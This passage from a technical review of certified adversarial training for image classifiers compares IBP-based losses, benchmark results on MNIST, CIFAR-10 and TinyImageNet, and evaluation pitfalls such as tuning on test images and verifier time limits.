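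Losses with interval bounds can also help when nobody intends to certify the network. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned these losses for adversarial accuracy instead, measured with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

Adversarial training with single-step attacks needs much less computation than training with PGD, but it can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while it remains robust to the single-step attack. With FGSM, the basic single-step attack, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

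A simpler penalty called ForwAbs worked as well. It ignores the ReLUs and computes only how much the linear layers would widen an interval:

width after layer k = |Wₖ| · (width after layer k − 1).

This takes one forward pass, about half the computation of full interval bounds. Ignoring the ReLUs can only overestimate the width, since a ReLU never widens an interval.

These methods probably work because they keep the network close to linear around each image. Earlier research linked catastrophic overfitting to a loss of this local linearity. PGD training also tends to produce more linear networks, and De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that the interval loss falls as the number of attack steps rises.

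The next table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent for CNN7 after a long training run of 160 epochs. N-FGSM is a single-step attack with added noise, which makes catastrophic overfitting less likely. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
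| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| Intervals only | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the interval-trained network resists attacks better than the one trained with ten-step PGD, although it was trained without attacks. Its lead at 16/255 is within the noise. At 8/255, interval training is more than ten points behind, and on CIFAR-100 both PGD versions outperform all the other methods.

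The choice between expressive losses matters more on deep networks. The interval loss of the untrained residual network is more than 10¹⁰ times that of CNN7. In the two-class example, lowering the interval margin from −6 to −6,000 would raise the MTL-IBP loss from 0.71 to about 600, but the Exp-IBP loss only from 0.19 to 0.37. When De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned both losses to make the residual network certifiable with intervals at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% and MTL-IBP close to zero. On SVHN at 12/255, adding MTL-IBP to N-FGSM caused catastrophic overfitting, which N-FGSM alone had avoided.

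## What clean and certified accuracy do the trained networks reach?

The best ReLU networks reach certified accuracies of about 98.5% and 94% on MNIST at the two standard radii, 65% and 36% on CIFAR-10, and 31% on TinyImageNet. The table below lists clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The rows from ordinary training to MTL-IBP come from CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues' benchmark. The CC-Dist row gives De Palma's averages over six runs, and the next two rows come from Melis and colleagues, who quote published figures for SortNet. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned MTL-IBP for *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and the last row shows the networks with the highest certified accuracy among those they list.

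| Training method | Relaxation in training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| PGD | none | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| Intervals | intervals | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
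| CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | intervals, small box | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | intervals, first layers | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | intervals, small box, first layers | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
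| MTL-IBP | intervals | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | intervals | – | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | intervals | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | none needed | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | intervals | – | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

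The choice of method makes little difference on MNIST, where the certified ReLU networks differ in accuracy by at most half a point at each radius. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is nine points higher with AD-CERT than with interval training.

Certified training still lowers clean accuracy a great deal on the colour datasets. Compared with ordinary training, AD-CERT loses 8 points on TinyImageNet, 12 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 38 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD training loses about 1, 3 and 13 points in the same three settings.

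SortNet, whose neurons need no relaxation, has 4.6 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 8/255 and slightly higher clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is eight points lower than AD-CERT's at 2/255 and ten points lower on TinyImageNet.

Mao and colleagues also compared their networks with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. Its guarantees hold only with high probability and are strongest for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. For the ℓ∞ ball, a recent version of randomised smoothing reached at most 51.98% certified accuracy at radius 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

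### Where the other images are lost

A perfect verifier would improve these results only slightly. The next table gives the percentage of test images in each category for AD-CERT, using figures from Melis and colleagues.

| Dataset and ε | Wrong without perturbation | An attack succeeds | Attacks fail, but no proof | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 93.98 |
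| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 28.19 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, better verification of this network could raise certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network misclassifies almost half the images even without perturbation, so further progress has to come from training or from a different kind of network.

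### CTBENCH and the lead of newer methods

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to rerun older methods under equal conditions, because papers usually copied published results, which often came from poor settings. They implemented two adversarial and six certified training methods in one codebase. For each benchmark, they trained CNN7 with every method on the same schedule. They then ran MN-BaB on all the networks from certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They tuned each method separately, including the penalty on large weights, the share of clean loss and the method's own settings.

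CTBENCH also corrected two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs used different statistics for the clean and robust losses within one training step, so the two losses effectively came from slightly different networks. Others split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part separately. CTBENCH computes the statistics once for the full batch.

Nearly every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over interval training in points of certified accuracy, first in the original publications and then in CTBENCH.

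| Dataset and ε | Published lead | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The lead nearly disappears on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it was already small. Over three random seeds at 8/255, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% and interval training 34.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28. Most of the lead remains on the other two benchmarks, so the newer methods do bring a real gain on colour images at small radii.

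A single setting can matter more than the choice of method. For interval training at 8/255, adding a very light penalty on large weights lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. Except for CROWN-IBP, the five other certified methods all lie within 0.3 points of 35.28%. Mao and colleagues could partly separate the effect of tuning from that of the code in one case, interval training on MNIST at 0.3. The published result was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in CTBENCH, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

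CTBENCH tunes for certified accuracy and treats clean accuracy as secondary. Two methods can therefore look unequal only because their networks are at different points on the same trade-off between certified and clean accuracy.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues compare training methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network from that method is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. For example, a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy and an MTL-IBP network with 79.87% and 64.54% can both be on a combined front, since the first has higher clean accuracy and the second has higher certified accuracy. Both networks have higher clean and certified accuracy than the SABR network in CTBENCH, which reaches 77.86% and 63.61%.

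To find the fronts, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each for every method and benchmark. After each trial, a statistical model predicts clean and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the search picks the settings predicted to extend the front most. It tunes about a dozen settings together, including the optimiser, the training radius, the length of the schedule's phases and the loss weights.

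Complete verification of every trial would take far too long, so the search scores networks with intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and only a selection from the resulting front goes to the complete verifier α,β-CROWN. This works well at 8/255, where the two ways of certifying rank the networks almost identically. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, however, the rank correlation was only 0.33 over ten networks, so the search may have discarded some whose robustness only branch-and-bound can prove.

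The table gives both ends of each front, as clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 2/255, highest clean | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest clean | 8/255, highest certified | TinyImageNet, highest clean | TinyImageNet, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
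| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, SABR reaches higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP but lower certified accuracy, and no network trained with intervals or CROWN-IBP is on the joint front. At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the front. Those trained with intervals or CROWN-IBP have higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than those trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. The differences are modest throughout. On MNIST at 0.3, retuned interval training reached 94.00%, slightly above every figure in the first table.

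CROWN-IBP gained most from the search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 3.8 points higher than in CTBENCH, and its clean accuracy is almost nine points higher. Kaulen and colleagues dropped loss fusion on CIFAR-10 and brought back the gradual shift from the clean loss to the loss on bounds, which later work had abandoned. At this radius, CROWN-IBP's lead in certified accuracy over training with intervals grew from about one point to five.

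The search also tuned the weight on CROWN-IBP bounds at the end of training, with interval bounds making up the rest. In the networks with the highest certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP bounds had full weight at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Because nobody built that preference into the search, this is good evidence that tighter bounds help at the smaller radius and intervals work better at the larger one.

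The results also weaken the case for distillation. Retuned SABR roughly matches CC-Dist at 2/255 without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's at nearly the same clean accuracy. Its interval loss had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.05 in CTBENCH, and its training radius was about 30% larger than the target. But distillation might gain just as much from similar tuning. Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT only lightly because complete verification takes so much computation.

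### Tuning on test images

Most of these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. With hundreds of trials, some settings will score well partly because they happen to suit those images.

Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on test images in their main experiments, to stay comparable with earlier work, and then measured the effect of doing so on CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the training images, tuned on those, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The resulting fronts lay below those from tuning on test images, entirely at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstate how well certified training generalises. Setting images aside also leaves fewer to train on, which may explain part of the drop.

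When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some settings did worse on average than others on the same front. They therefore treat only differences above 0.5 points as meaningful.

By that standard, most of the ranking at 8/255 is undecided. Melis and colleagues ran each method three times, and certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT, 35.05% for MTL-IBP and 34.68% for CC-Dist. The gap between AD-CERT and MTL-IBP is smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation of 0.90. SortNet's lead at this radius is far too large for such noise to explain.

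### The verifier and its time limit

The newer methods depend on a strong verifier to different degrees, as the figures of Mao and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show (in per cent):

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

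With interval training and CROWN-IBP training included, the methods' ranking by accuracy certified with intervals is the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy certified with MN-BaB. Interval training comes first in the interval ranking, so it is still the best choice for anyone who needs a certificate within milliseconds, at least at this radius and for ReLU networks.

With a strong verifier, the time limit matters much less. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found nearly the same networks on the fronts with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds. A longer limit raises certified accuracy a little, but Kaulen and colleagues would rather the field aimed for networks that are quick to verify than spent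 ever more time on the last few images.

### Can adversarially trained networks be certified?

The entries near 0% for PGD training come from Mao and colleagues, who tested ten images per network. If none of the ten can be certified, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is even weaker on TinyImageNet, because the PGD-trained network misclassifies more than half of all images, and a misclassified image cannot count as certified.

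De Palma tested four adversarially trained teachers on the first 500 images of each test set, with up to 600 seconds per image. The table compares these teachers with their CC-Dist students.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher certified (%) | Student certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

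The claim of near-zero certifiability holds on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet, at least for this teacher. The first 500 TinyImageNet images are easier than average, since CC-Dist certifies only 27.6% over the full test set. If the teacher's rate fell in proportion, it would be about 15%, which is below the 19.8% of interval training in CTBENCH, but the teacher's clean accuracy is 20 points higher. On ImageNet64 the first 500 images are much harder than average, so the zero there is less informative. The small radius may explain the TinyImageNet result, because it leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, but De Palma did not test this.

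Networks without certificates can be more robust than certified ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues reached an adversarial accuracy of 42.55% with PGD training for 30 epochs instead of 240, and the stronger method EDAC reached 42.48% in CTBENCH, compared with 36.69% for AD-CERT. The PGD-trained network in CTBENCH resisted attacks no better than the certified ones, but it was a weak baseline. Certified training makes it possible to prove robustness, but at this radius it lowers clean accuracy and, as far as attacks can show, reduces robustness by about six points.

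### Larger images

The largest benchmark here is ImageNet64, with 1,000 classes. De Palma's CC-Dist networks average 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy on it at ε = 1/255. The certified figure is more than twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues reached with interval training in 2018. The adversarially trained teacher has 40.30% clean accuracy, so certified training loses more clean accuracy on ImageNet64 than on TinyImageNet.

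A radius of 1/255 is also tiny, since it lets each colour value change by at most one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Results at 8/255, a change that is still hard for a person to notice, exist only for the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the box around one image. Brightening a colour photograph by ten steps takes it outside the box at every radius used here, and small rotations or stickers on an object usually do too.

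The same methods are difficult to extend to other measures of distance. Mao and colleagues give the example of Euclidean distance with a radius of 1, a typical value in randomised smoothing. Any single pixel could then change from black to white. The smallest box that contains all the allowed perturbed images therefore contains every possible image, and interval bounds on it are useless.

Measuring certified accuracy also requires the correct labels, which a deployed system does not have. For a new image, a verifier can prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout the box, but not that the answer is right.

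An image can receive a certificate even if someone has tampered with it. If an attacker changes an image by at most ε and the verifier certifies the altered version at radius ε, the original lies inside the certified box, so the network gives both images the same answer and the attack has no effect. If the attacker changes the image by more than ε, this guarantee no longer applies, and the altered image may receive a valid certificate for the wrong class.

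A missing certificate does not show that an image has been altered, since many unaltered images have none. With AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, a system that answered only when it had a certificate would reject at least 14% of unaltered images at 2/255 and 18% at 8/255 despite classifying them correctly.
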